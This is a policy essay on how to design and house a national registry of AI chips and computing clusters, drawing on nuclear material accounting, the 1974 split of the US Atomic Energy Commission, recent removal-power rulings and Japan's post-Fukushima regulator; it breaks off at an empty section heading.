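# Who should keep a national compute registry: independence and legal powers

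## What a compute registry records and what its keeper must be able to do

A compute registry is an official record of AI chips and computing clusters that lists their owners, locations and computing capacity. Governments already keep comparable records of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear material. The registry keeper is the public body that collects, checks and stores this information. A ministry of industry or science is an obvious candidate because it may understand the chip business better than any other part of government. But it is also responsible for helping that business grow, and an accurate count can interfere with that work. A country that wants a registry therefore has to decide whether a body that promotes the industry can keep an honest record, and what legal powers any keeper needs.

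### Chips, clusters and registry entries

An AI chip is a processor built to do a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up most of the work of training an AI model (setting its internal numbers from data) and of running it afterwards. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that policy writers still use as a unit of measure, does roughly 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training. A computing cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one training job. Laws usually define a cluster by its operations per second, roughly the number of chips times the speed of each.

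A registry should record each owner's computing capacity because capacity determines how quickly the owner could complete a large training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and bar anyone from holding more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform 10^24 operations in about three days, while 16 take about five years. A registry can therefore ignore many small owners, provided its keeper can tell when a single buyer has divided its chips among them.

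An entry needs to record the hardware's identifier, owner, operator, site, capacity and history of transfers. Owner and operator are separate fields because much of the industry rents its hardware. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a worldwide chip register posted on the forum LessWrong, gives as examples OpenAI renting from Microsoft and Anthropic renting from Google and Amazon.

The identifier can be a serial number for each chip or a count of each type at each site. A count is easy to collect and probably good enough for estimating national capacity. But it is poor at catching smuggling, because an operator who has secretly sold a hundred chips can borrow another hundred for the inspection. Most manufacturers already issue serial numbers, but the *OHGOOD* design calls for identifiers that are hard to remove, hard to forge and readable by software, such as a cryptographic key held inside the chip.

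A keeper could also look for large data centers, which are conspicuous and draw a lot of power. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue for tracking chips instead, because the chip supply chain is narrow, covert data centers may be hard to detect, and improvements in distributed training (splitting one job across distant sites) will let many data centers act as one.

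A compute registry is different from a registry of AI models, which several writers have proposed separately. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register their most capable models before release, listing each model's size, the computing used in training, the type and source of the data, and the results of any safety tests. An inspector can count chips, since each is in one place at a time, but a developer can copy a model file without anyone outside noticing. The two registries would also cover different companies. A cloud provider with 100,000 chips and no model of its own would appear only in the compute registry. Comparing the two registries could reveal missing information, for example when a developer reports a training run that its registered chips could not have carried out.

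### Why states would want one, and whom the proposals name

Export control motivates most American proposals. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a record of who should have each chip gives investigators a place to start when some go missing. Domestic oversight is another reason, because a government that wants rules for very large training runs has to know who can carry one out. Countries might also one day agree to limit AI development, and each would then have to collect declarations, the reports that operators file with the registry keeper, in a form that other countries could check.

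*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written by the research group Convergence Analysis before the 2024 US election, names the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, as the registry's keeper. BIS proposed a reporting rule for AI developers and computing clusters in 2024. Convergence Analysis found that registering chips at the factory would be fairly easy because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market, so the government would need only two or three companies to comply. Registering later sales is harder because the US government has no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between themselves, and allies would probably resent the attempt. The group also judged BIS severely underfunded, and a president who orders BIS to build a registry cannot normally give it new money without Congress.

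The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in 2025, relies on location checks for exported chips. Its sponsors welcomed the White House's support for such checks that July, according to Reuters' *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025). The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce verify "the ownership and location" of exported chips, as quoted in The Digital Insider's *Congress pushes GPS tracking for every exported semiconductor*. The article also includes a complaint that this amounts to surveillance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which defends the bill, replies that chip operators already track each chip's power use and temperature, which reveal more than a rough location.

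Proposals with an international aim name other keepers. *OHGOOD* gives the register to an international non-profit and leaves investigation and prosecution to national regulators. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence and law-enforcement agencies locate the chips, within a coalition led by the United States and China, while a technical body coordinates verification. For model registries, McKernon and colleagues want national governments to run them directly, and a Carnegie Endowment (2023) proposal suggests a secure office in an agency such as the Department of Commerce.

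American proposals repeatedly put the registry in the Commerce Department. The practical case is clear because the department already runs export controls, but it also promotes American business.

### The nuclear model

States have kept national ledgers of nuclear material, checked by foreign inspectors, for about half a century. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna bases its comprehensive safeguards agreements on a model text called INFCIRC/153. A state that signs one accepts inspection of all its nuclear material in peaceful use. Paragraph 7 requires the state to maintain a system to account for and control that material, and the IAEA to verify the system's findings, partly by taking its own measurements. Under paragraph 31, the IAEA must make full use of the national system and avoid duplicating its work unnecessarily. According to a later IAEA article, the 1970 drafters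 wanted a national organization in each state to lay the foundations for international safeguards as far as possible.

Paragraph 32 sets out what the national accounting system should contain. The state divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas", zones for which it records everything that enters and leaves. It measures stocks and flows, takes physical inventories, investigates differences between what a shipper says it sent and what the receiver says arrived, and reports to the IAEA. The basic sum for each area over a period is:

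material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The same sum works for a data center. If a site starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and ships out 500, it should end the year with 11,500. If a count finds only 11,460, then 40 are missing. Nuclear accountants have to decide how much of such a gap is measurement error, because nobody can weigh plutonium in a pipe exactly. Chips can be counted individually, so the gap should be zero. But chips are harder to track in other ways, because they give off no radiation for a detector to pick up and have many more lawful owners.

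These paragraphs leave each state to decide which national body does the accounting. The best-known rule on independence comes from another branch of nuclear law. Article 8(2) of the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires each party to ensure "an effective separation" between the functions of its nuclear regulator and those of any body concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy. This principle, called separation of functions, is that whoever checks an industry should not also promote it. The IAEA's General Safety Requirements Part 1, a standard on how governments should organize safety regulation, also requires the regulator to be effectively independent in its safety decisions and functionally separate from bodies that could unduly influence them.

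Both texts are about safety. Articles 2 and 3 limit the convention to the safety of land-based civil nuclear power plants, so anyone who cites Article 8(2) to support an independent compute registry is extending a rule written for officials who decide whether a reactor may run.

There is only guidance for the accounting authority, but that guidance also favors independence. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Establishing and Maintaining State Safeguards Infrastructure* (2018) recommends that the authority be independent of the operators it controls and sit high enough in government to use that independence. It gives the example of an accounting authority that began in a ministry of trade and energy and moved to the environment ministry because the first ministry had ties to the nuclear industry. The guide allows a country with little nuclear activity to put the authority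 in a ministry of science and technology. In its 2021 guidelines for peer reviews of national systems, the IAEA is stricter and expects the authority to be legally and administratively separate from bodies that develop or promote nuclear energy. These reviews take place only at a state's request.

The safety rule applies less strongly to a registry keeper than to a safety regulator. A safety regulator makes large judgments about acceptable risk, where a promoter's bias can do obvious damage. Counting requires less judgment, but a keeper still decides where the reporting threshold lies, who gets an exemption, which sites to visit and whether 40 missing chips are a clerical error. A ministry that has just spent two years persuading a company to build in its country may well prefer to treat the missing chips as a clerical error.

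### Independence on paper and in practice

Legal independence means protections written in law, such as a fixed term for the head of the body, its own budget and the power to make its own rules. Practical independence is the degree to which the body actually decides against the government or the industry. A body can have either one without the other. A commission with every statutory protection may never decide against a minister, while an office inside a ministry may have a long record of doing so.

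The 2018 IAEA guide covers how an authority's leaders are appointed and dismissed, whom the authority reports to, how appeals are handled, its technical expertise, and how reliable its staffing and funding are. It states that nobody can guarantee the authority's effectiveness or independence without a sufficient budget.

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. Even without bribery, a keeper that relies on chip companies to explain the technology, hires from them and loses staff back to them can end up seeing most problems as they do. The IAEA guide mentions the domestic nuclear industry as a source of recruits, which is sensible because the skills are there. A compute registry would have to recruit from the chip industry in much the same way.

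### Five powers

Independence is of little use to a keeper that cannot make anyone answer its letters. Whichever body has the job, it needs five powers in statute:

1. To define who must report, including which chips count and above what threshold.
2. To demand reports, on a schedule and on request.
3. To require operators to keep records, and to produce them.
4. To enter premises and compare the records with the hardware.
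5. To punish those who fail to report, report falsely or obstruct an inspection.

The list closely follows nuclear practice. Under the 2021 guidelines, IAEA reviewers ask whether the national authority can issue binding rules, obtain reports and documents, enter nuclear premises at any time and impose sanctions.

### One chip, from factory to scrap

A manufacturer gives each finished chip a serial number and reports the chip if it meets the registry's definition of a covered chip. In 2023 Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 to fall outside the US export rules then in force, and a registry threshold would invite the same response. The keeper therefore needs authority to change the definition by regulation, which is ordinarily quicker than amending a law.

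When a cloud company buys chips, the *OHGOOD* design requires the sale to be reported to the register within about seven days. The buyer must confirm the sale, because a seller could otherwise claim to have passed on chips that are still in its own warehouse. The buyer must also name its true owners, so that nobody can hide behind a shell company. The statute must therefore let the keeper demand reports from buyers as well as chip makers.

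The company installs the chip in a rack and rents it out, perhaps by the hour and to many customers. Reviewing every short rental separately would overwhelm the keeper, so it relies mainly on its power to require records. The company logs who rented what and for how long, and hands over the log when the keeper asks.

An inspector needs a power of entry to check that a chip is where the registry lists it. In the United States, that usually means the owner's consent or a warrant. Remote checks could make visits rarer. A chip holding a secret key can answer a signal from a server whose location the keeper knows. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one thousandth of a second shows that the chip is within 150 kilometers of the server. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the key can fake the reply, so visits would still be needed.

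After a few years the cloud company sells the chip to a small firm. If the buyer is below the threshold, the registry can stop following the chip, though under the *OHGOOD* design it would keep a record such as the retailer's order number and audit sellers who release chips in bulk. If the buyer is abroad, the keeper can still require the seller to report the export, but its inspectors have no right of entry in the buyer's country, so oversight there has to come from export licensing or an agreement with the other government.

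Finally, an owner may report that a chip has been destroyed, which is the most convenient report for someone who wants it off the books. When a state declares nuclear material used up, safeguards end only when the IAEA itself determines that the material is consumed, too diluted to matter or practicably irrecoverable. A registry keeper would likewise want the recycler's paperwork, a right to visit the recycler and a penalty for lying. *OHGOOD* includes graduated penalties, from warning letters to criminal charges, and a deposit. The manufacturer pays perhaps 5 percent of the chip's cost, and whoever owns the chip gets the deposit back in five yearly instalments if the registration is in order. On a $40,000 chip that is $400 a year, and an unclaimed instalment gives the keeper a reason to investigate. But the deposit runs out after the fifth year, around the time owners start to scrap or sell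 off old chips, and from then on the keeper can rely only on penalties.

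## The United States splits its Atomic Energy Commission

The United States separated nuclear regulation from nuclear promotion twenty years before the Convention on Nuclear Safety called for other countries to do so. Until 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) built the country's nuclear weapons, helped companies develop reactors and decided whether those reactors were safe enough to run. Congress abolished it that year and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The split is an obvious precedent for keeping a compute registry out of the Commerce Department, but the evidence that it improved regulation is weaker than its reputation suggests.

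### One agency with three jobs

Congress created the five-member AEC in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act gave the government a near monopoly on nuclear technology and focused on weapons. By the early 1950s, American officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would overtake them in civilian reactors. In 1954 Congress passed a new act that opened the technology to private companies and made a commercial nuclear industry a national goal. It also required the AEC to protect the public from radiation. Walker and Wellock (2010), two Nuclear Regulatory Commission historians, judge in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that the duties to make weapons, promote commercial power and regulate it proved incompatible in a single agency.

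As promoters of nuclear power, the AEC's leaders had reason to care about safety, since an accident could destroy the industry or set it back by years. But they also worried that strict rules would frighten off investors. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby warned that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". That January the AEC had announced a program for companies willing to build demonstration plants. It offered them research in its own laboratories, research subsidies and seven years' free use of government fuel. The AEC's regulatory staff then had to judge plants that the agency was subsidizing.

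The AEC licensed reactors in two steps. A company could get a construction permit if the AEC found "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, and the company settled the remaining questions before applying for an operating license. By the time the AEC decided on that license, the company had already paid for a reactor. According to Walker and Wellock, AEC officials knew this two-step approach was disputable but saw no alternative while the technology was so new.

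### What the critics found

The AEC's first big safety dispute began in January 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor (a type that makes more fuel than it uses) on Lake Erie. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had reservations. The commissioners granted the permit anyway, which led to a bitter argument with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress. Walker and Wellock see this as an early sign that the AEC's wish to promote nuclear power could affect its judgment on safety.

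It probably was, but the Joint Committee was in a hurry too. In the same year, two of its members introduced a bill to make the AEC build six pilot plants itself, and Congress narrowly rejected it. A separate regulator would have faced the same impatient politicians.

The AEC drew more critics during the 1960s. According to the NRC's *Our History*, they mainly complained that the AEC's rules were too weak on radiation limits, reactor safety, plant siting and environmental protection. A federal appeals court agreed with them on environmental protection in the 1971 Calvert Cliffs case, ruling that the AEC's environmental reviews fell short of what the law required. The AEC then had to reorganize its licensing work and hire more staff.

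The fight over emergency core cooling systems did more to expose disagreement inside the AEC's own laboratories. These systems remove heat from a reactor when it loses its normal cooling water, and critics doubted that the existing designs would work. The AEC held hearings on the question between January 1972 and July 1973. Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, testified that he and his colleagues had not known at first that anyone in the nuclear community shared their views. He said they were surprised to meet men at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the National Reactor Testing Station whose views were close to theirs and quite different from the AEC's official position. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission (2019)* reproduces his testimony.

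Ford was an opponent describing what other people thought, so his account should be treated with some caution. But in December 1973 the AEC announced new requirements for the cooling systems, which suggests that the critics had found a real problem. It also shows that an agency with a mission to promote nuclear power could hold a long public hearing and then change its rules.

The AEC's poor safeguards against theft of privately held nuclear material are a less famous failure, but one closer to the work of a compute registry. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' report *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (June 1974) put the plutonium and enriched uranium authorized for private licensees at about a million pounds, around half of it suitable for weapons. The AEC conceded that skilled terrorists might make a bomb with 44 pounds of plutonium. Yet an internal AEC study had found the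 safeguards on this material "entirely inadequate" to prevent theft, partly, it said, because the AEC's Regulatory Division gave them less attention than reactor safety.

The neglect occurred inside the regulatory half of the agency, so it is hard to explain simply as promoters corrupting regulators. Staff who guarded and tracked nuclear material had to compete with colleagues trying to prevent meltdowns. Moving the whole division to a new commission would have moved the problem too. A registry keeper could be neglected in the same way inside any agency with a more dramatic job, even one that has never had a promotional role.

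### Half-measures

The AEC first tried to manage the conflict by reorganizing. In 1961 it moved the regulatory staff from the General Manager, who ran the operating programs, to a Director of Regulation who reported directly to the commissioners. In 1963 it moved them from its headquarters in Germantown, Maryland, to offices in Bethesda. But the same five commissioners were still responsible for both promotion and regulation. The Senate Committee on Government Operations noted that their development work outweighed their regulatory work "many times over" in money, people and facilities.

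The committee's budget figures show that the imbalance was shrinking before the split. In the 1969 fiscal year, regulation received $9 million of the $239 million that the AEC spent on developing and regulating civilian reactors, or 3.8 percent. By 1974 it received $54 million of $386 million, or 14 percent. This sixfold increase outpaced growth in the number of plants running, under construction or planned, which rose from 104 to 247 over the same period. Even so, only 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 employees worked in regulation in 1974.

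In 1973 the AEC itself asked for a legal separation of its promotional and regulatory work. President Nixon proposed one that June as part of a much larger reorganization of energy agencies, and in November, with fuel running short, he asked Congress to take up the nuclear part on its own. Concern about energy supply probably did more than concern about reactor safety to get the bill passed. A budget office memorandum in the White House's file *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974) lists consolidating energy research among the bill's major purposes, along with separating promotion from regulation, which it calls "a reform long sought by many groups".

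The original bill would have changed little for the regulators. It would have renamed the AEC the Nuclear Energy Commission and kept the Regulatory Division intact under its Director. The commission would also have had to rely on the development agency's staff or outside contractors for safety research. The Senate committee rewrote these parts because it thought a regulator without its own researchers would not be properly separate.

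### What the 1974 act did

President Ford signed the *Energy Reorganization Act* on October 11, 1974, and the two successor agencies opened on January 19, 1975. The act abolished the AEC and transferred all its functions to the new Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), except those it expressly assigned elsewhere. ERDA therefore received the weapons program, naval reactors, the national laboratories and reactor development. Congress added federal research on coal, solar and geothermal energy, and put a single administrator in charge. Three years later ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy.

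The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's licensing and related regulatory work, along with the staff and licensing boards that did it. The rest of the AEC's work went to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). About 1,970 people went to the NRC and 6,320 to ERDA. The White House expected the NRC to have about $140 million in its first year and ERDA nearly $4.2 billion.

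Congress gave the NRC three offices, for reactors, for nuclear materials and safeguards, and for research. This addressed the complaint about neglected safeguards, because the head of the safeguards office now had the same access to the commissioners as the head of the reactor office. The safeguards office also had to test licensed companies' internal accounting systems, while ERDA continued to guard its own material. For research, the act required other federal agencies to give the NRC information and physical access to their facilities. The NRC could also license some of ERDA's projects, including storage facilities for highly radioactive waste and demonstration reactors that supplied a utility's customers.

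Section 201 of the act contains the legal protections. The President appoints five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. They serve five-year terms that end in different years, so a new President inherits most of them. Three members make a quorum, and each has one vote and full access to the commission's information. The President chooses the chairman and can demote him at any time, but may remove a commissioner only "for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress had used the same words in 1914 for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, and that wording became important in 2026.

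### The argument for separation

The case for splitting an agency like the AEC runs roughly as follows:

1. An agency with a duty to make an industry grow treats growth as success.
2. Checking the industry properly sometimes slows growth or embarrasses it.
3. When the evidence is uncertain, the leaders of a combined agency will lean toward the job with more money and political support.
4. Outsiders cannot tell which decisions leaned that way, so they come to distrust the sound ones too.
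5. Internal walls do not help much, because the same people sit above them.
6. A separate agency removes the conflict without losing too much expertise.

The AEC's history supports most of this. Libby's remark and the 1955 subsidies show how the agency thought about growth, and it issued the breeder permit despite its own advisers' unease. The 1961 and 1963 changes failed to satisfy anyone for long, which is decent evidence against relying on internal walls. The point about distrust has the best support. According to the NRC, by 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies for promotion and regulation. An industry would normally defend a regulator that favored it, but the AEC's approval was no longer worth much to the companies that received it.

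Checking reactor safety conflicts less with promoting the industry than it might seem, because a meltdown would hurt reactor sales, and the AEC's leaders knew this. A body that promotes AI has less of this incentive to keep an accurate registry, because a few thousand missing chips do not cause an explosion or an evacuation, and perhaps nobody outside that body would ever learn of them. The conflict of interest may therefore be worse for counting chips than for regulating reactor safety, even though counting leaves less room for judgment.

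The hope that separation would sacrifice little expertise depended on action by Congress. By the Senate committee's figures, the planned operating budget for regulation rose from $54.4 million to $125.4 million with the split, and safety research appears to account for $53 million of the new total. A registry keeper separated from the Commerce Department would need similar support, such as its own chip engineers and a legal right to see the department's export records. Without these, it would have to rely for its facts on a department that also promotes industry.

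### Decisions or trust?

There is little sign that the NRC immediately decided cases differently from the AEC. It started with the AEC's regulatory staff and rules, and its first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner. The NRC says both agencies worked on the same broad issues. Its larger changes came after March 1979, when an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania melted about half of a reactor's core. The NRC then put much more weight on operator training and on small equipment failures that can grow into large accidents, which four years of legal separation had not led it to do.

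The split gave the regulators their own research program, a safeguards office of equal rank and commissioners who did not also have to promote nuclear power. These were real gains, but Congress could have provided the first two inside the AEC.

The NRC (2014), in a post on its history blog, credits the separation with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry", but the agency is judging its own founding and cites no measure of public opinion. Arguments about reactor safety stayed bitter through the 1970s. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the official history of the breakup, ends in the early 1980s, when the NRC and the Department of Energy survived attempts to dismantle them. Separation seems to have removed one good reason for distrust and left several others.

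### The complaint that separation made regulation slow

Many supporters of nuclear power think the split went too far. *Atomic Insights' Smoking gun*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, argues that the 1974 act probably contributed more to the slowdown of nuclear power than any other law. The reasoning is that a regulator with no stake in the industry takes the blame for an accident but gets no credit for cheap or clean electricity, so it will keep asking for more studies. The NRC now charges companies for its reviews, so they also pay for the extra studies.

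In 1974 the Senate Committee on Government Operations cited projections of 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but the country ended up with about a hundred. The regulator cannot have caused the whole gap, because electricity demand grew more slowly after the oil crisis than planners had expected, and building costs and interest rates rose.

Congress raised the NRC's budget by two-thirds in the early 2000s to handle an expected wave of applications, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a July 2026 report by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues for the Energy Innovation Reform Project (EIRP). The wave never came, and the NRC shrank again. Slow licensing may have discouraged some companies from applying, but a shortage of NRC staff was not what held the industry back in those years.

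The NRC also changed after 1974. In 2000 it introduced an oversight process that directed more attention to the largest risks, and in 2019, on instructions from Congress, it began work on a licensing route for new types of reactor. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. Congress thus accepted part of the complaint but kept the NRC separate from the officials who promote nuclear energy.

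The complaint has less force against a compute registry, because a keeper that only counts chips does not decide whether a data center may open. If the keeper were indifferent to the benefits of AI, an operator would face some paperwork and perhaps an unwelcome inspection, but would not be denied a license. The complaint would have more force if Congress later gave the same body power to approve large clusters or training runs.

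### The NRC loses its protection

The pressure on the NRC since 2025 has come from the White House. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order requiring independent commissions to send their significant draft rules to the White House for review, as ordinary departments already did. In May he signed Executive Order 14300, which concerned only the NRC. It set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, called for a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules, and told the commissioners to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. This last instruction restored a little of the promotional outlook that Congress had tried to remove from the regulator in 1974.

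On June 13, 2025, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman whose term ran until 2029, without citing any of the grounds for removal in the 1974 act. The May order had also called for staff cuts, although it allowed some teams to grow, and the NRC lost experienced staff that year while it was supposed to be rewriting its rules. When federal funding lapsed in October, the NRC posted a notice on its website saying that normal operations had stopped, but that critical safety work and work specified in Executive Order 14300 would continue.

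The President's legal power to dismiss someone like Hanson depended on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court upheld limits on removing members of the FTC. Trump had fired two FTC commissioners in March 2025, again without citing cause, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, and the majority overruled the 1935 decision.

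Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, so officials who use that power act for the President, who must be able to remove them at will. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates businesses, decides cases and sues in federal court, and the majority had no doubt that this was executive power. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the ruling upset more than a century of law and left lower courts to guess how far it reached.

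The decision directly concerns only the FTC. But the NRC's removal clause has the same wording, and the NRC does the same kinds of work, since it writes rules, licenses companies and fines them. A court seems unlikely to enforce the clause, though it is still in the statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of such commissions probably now serve at the President's pleasure.

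The Federal Reserve is the main exception. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that on the same day the Court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, could stay in office while her case continued. The Court relied on the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the early national banks and which a new compute registry office would lack.

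### What an American registry keeper could have

Protection against dismissal now depends on what an official does. A keeper that could write reporting rules, demand records, enter data centers and punish false declarations would be using executive power against private companies, so its leaders would almost certainly be removable at will, wherever Congress put them and however long their terms.

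Congress could try to protect the record by separating it from enforcement. The majority in *Slaughter* left room for bodies that exercise no executive power, so an office that only stored and analyzed declarations might keep a head protected from removal. But that office could not make anyone file, and the agency that could would still answer to the President. An outside audit looks more promising. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, could compare a sample of registry entries with the keeper's inspection reports and publish the discrepancies, without giving orders to any company.

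A statute could also protect staff beneath the head from removal, such as a chief registrar whom the head appoints. Courts have allowed Congress to limit the removal of some junior officers of this kind. The Congressional Research Service warns that *Slaughter* may have put those decisions in doubt too, so a statute should not depend on them.

Congress still controls procedure and can require Senate consent for appointments, a quorum before a commission acts, and more than a bare majority for some decisions. The Congressional Research Service points out that such rules can limit the President's control but may also leave an agency slow or unable to act. For a registry, these effects would depend largely on which decisions need the extra votes.

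Suppose the keeper has five commissioners, three of them from the President's party, and needs four votes to grant an exemption or raise the reporting threshold. A President who wants to spare a favored company can dismiss the other two members, but the remaining three still cannot grant the exemption. He would have to find replacements whom the Senate will confirm. He might succeed, since a rule on party membership would still let him choose friendly independents, but it would take time and happen in public. Inspections should not require four votes, because the President could then stop them by dismissing two commissioners. The statute should therefore include the duty to file declarations, and the staff should be able to collect them and visit sites without waiting for a vote.

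## Japan and India move nuclear regulation away from its promoters

Until 2012, Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The United States had split its Atomic Energy Commission almost four decades earlier. The Fukushima accident led Japan's parliament to create a separate regulator, which took over the country's nuclear material accounts from the science ministry in April 2013. That transfer is the nearest precedent for moving a compute registry from one body to another. India's nuclear regulator had no statute of its own until December 2025, when parliament provided one in the same law that opened nuclear power to private companies.

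### A safety agency inside the economy ministry

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), regulated Japan's power reactors. A Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office set safety policy and double-checked NISA's work. World Nuclear News' *New Japanese regulator takes over* notes that many people saw a potential conflict of interest in METI both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

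On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and fuel in three reactors melted. Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an investigation commission (NAIIC) that was independent of the government and had a legal right to demand documents. Its ten members and their staff interviewed 1,167 people. NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) calls the accident "manmade" and blames collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

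Much of the evidence concerns safety work that TEPCO put off with NISA's knowledge. After Japan revised its earthquake guidelines in 2006, NISA told operators to reassess their plants. TEPCO had until June 2009, but it decided on its own to finish in January 2016. Its early results showed that the plant needed many reinforcements, but by the day of the earthquake it had added none to the three reactors that melted down.

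NISA and TEPCO had also known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power, but NISA gave no specific instructions. It neither published nor recorded its evaluations of the tsunami defenses or its requests to reconsider them, so no outsider could find out what the agency knew. A registry keeper that wanted to spare a company could likewise settle a discrepancy over the telephone and write nothing down.

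NISA's handling of blackouts was worse. It told operators they need not plan for a total loss of power because the chance was small, and then asked them to write the justification for this. NAIIC had to use its legal powers to get the evidence after NISA failed to answer several requests.

### How the operators kept the rules weak

TEPCO influenced the regulators largely through the Federation of Electric Power Companies, the utilities' lobbying group. In 1991 a panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission left precautions against severe accidents to the operators' judgment. When the regulators began to favor binding rules in 2010, the utilities lobbied to delay the rules. They feared expensive changes to existing reactors and that opponents of nuclear power would cite new rules in court as proof that the old ones had been inadequate. The regulators shared the second fear because they had told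 the public for years that the plants were safe. Power companies were also improperly involved in developing an engineering society's method for estimating tsunami heights, which NISA accepted without checking.

NAIIC concluded that a lack of expertise had led to regulatory capture. Staff rotation probably contributed. Japanese ministries usually move career officials to a new post every two or three years, while a utility engineer may spend decades on one type of reactor. A newly arrived official has to ask the company how the plant works, and is likely to move on before learning enough to judge the answers.

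It is less clear how much of the failure came from NISA's place inside METI. NAIIC says this arrangement made the problem worse, which seems right. But the Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside METI, also went along with the delays and protected the industry's plans. In 2006 it started to revise its emergency guidelines, then worried that new precautions would alarm residents and turn them against a plan to burn plutonium fuel. NAIIC also warned that renaming institutions would not solve the problem. Its chairman blamed Japanese habits such as "reflexive obedience", but that explanation is hard to test and gives lawmakers little they can act on.

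### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

The Diet passed the *Act on the Establishment of the Nuclear Regulation Authority* (2012) in June 2012, shortly before its investigators delivered their report. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened that September with a chairman and four commissioners. It is an external organ of the Ministry of the Environment. Japanese law uses this form for commissions that are attached to a ministry but not under its daily direction. The act requires the commissioners to exercise their authority independently and lets them issue their own regulations.

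The prime minister appoints the commissioners for five-year terms with the consent of both houses of the Diet. Nobody who works for a nuclear operator may serve. The prime minister can dismiss a commissioner for incapacity or misconduct, but must first hear the NRA's opinion and obtain the consent of both houses. This protection is stronger than any American commissioner ever had, since the President never needed the Senate's consent to a dismissal. However, a prime minister with comfortable majorities in both houses could probably get their consent.

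The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) is less independent in its funding. Its *FY2013 Annual Report* gives a budget of 63.3 billion yen, of which 46.1 billion came from a special government account for energy measures. The NRA has no independent income to rely on if a hostile government cuts its budget.

Parliament also tried to stop officials from moving between regulation and promotion. The act's supplementary provisions bar staff of the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA)'s secretariat from transferring to government bodies that promote nuclear energy. Without this rule, officials hoping for a good job at METI would have a reason not to annoy it. NAIIC wanted no exceptions, but the act allowed them for five years where there were "unavoidable grounds", in the NRA's English translation.

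The rule covers only departures, so METI officials can still join the NRA. In 2022 former METI officials held the three most senior posts in its secretariat. In February 2023 the commissioners voted four to one for changes that moved the limit on reactors' operating lives into a law that METI administers. This returned an important decision to the ministry that promotes nuclear power, though the dissent of the geologist Akira Ishiwatari suggests real debate among the commissioners.

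The NRA also had to build up its expertise. NISA had relied on a separate technical body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, for inspections and safety analysis. The act required the government to abolish that body and move its staff into the NRA. The merger took place on March 1, 2014, and increased the NRA's staff from 545 to 1,025. A registry keeper with no chip engineers might do better to take over an existing team than to recruit one person at a time.

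NRA commissioners also may not take donations from nuclear operators, and must disclose any they received in the three years before taking office. At least two people from the NRA attend each interview with a company it regulates, and the NRA publishes a summary that names those present. These rules cost little and directly address the problem of NISA's missing records. A registry keeper could adopt them even inside a ministry, although it would have to remove commercial secrets before publishing the summaries.

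### How the nuclear accounts changed hands

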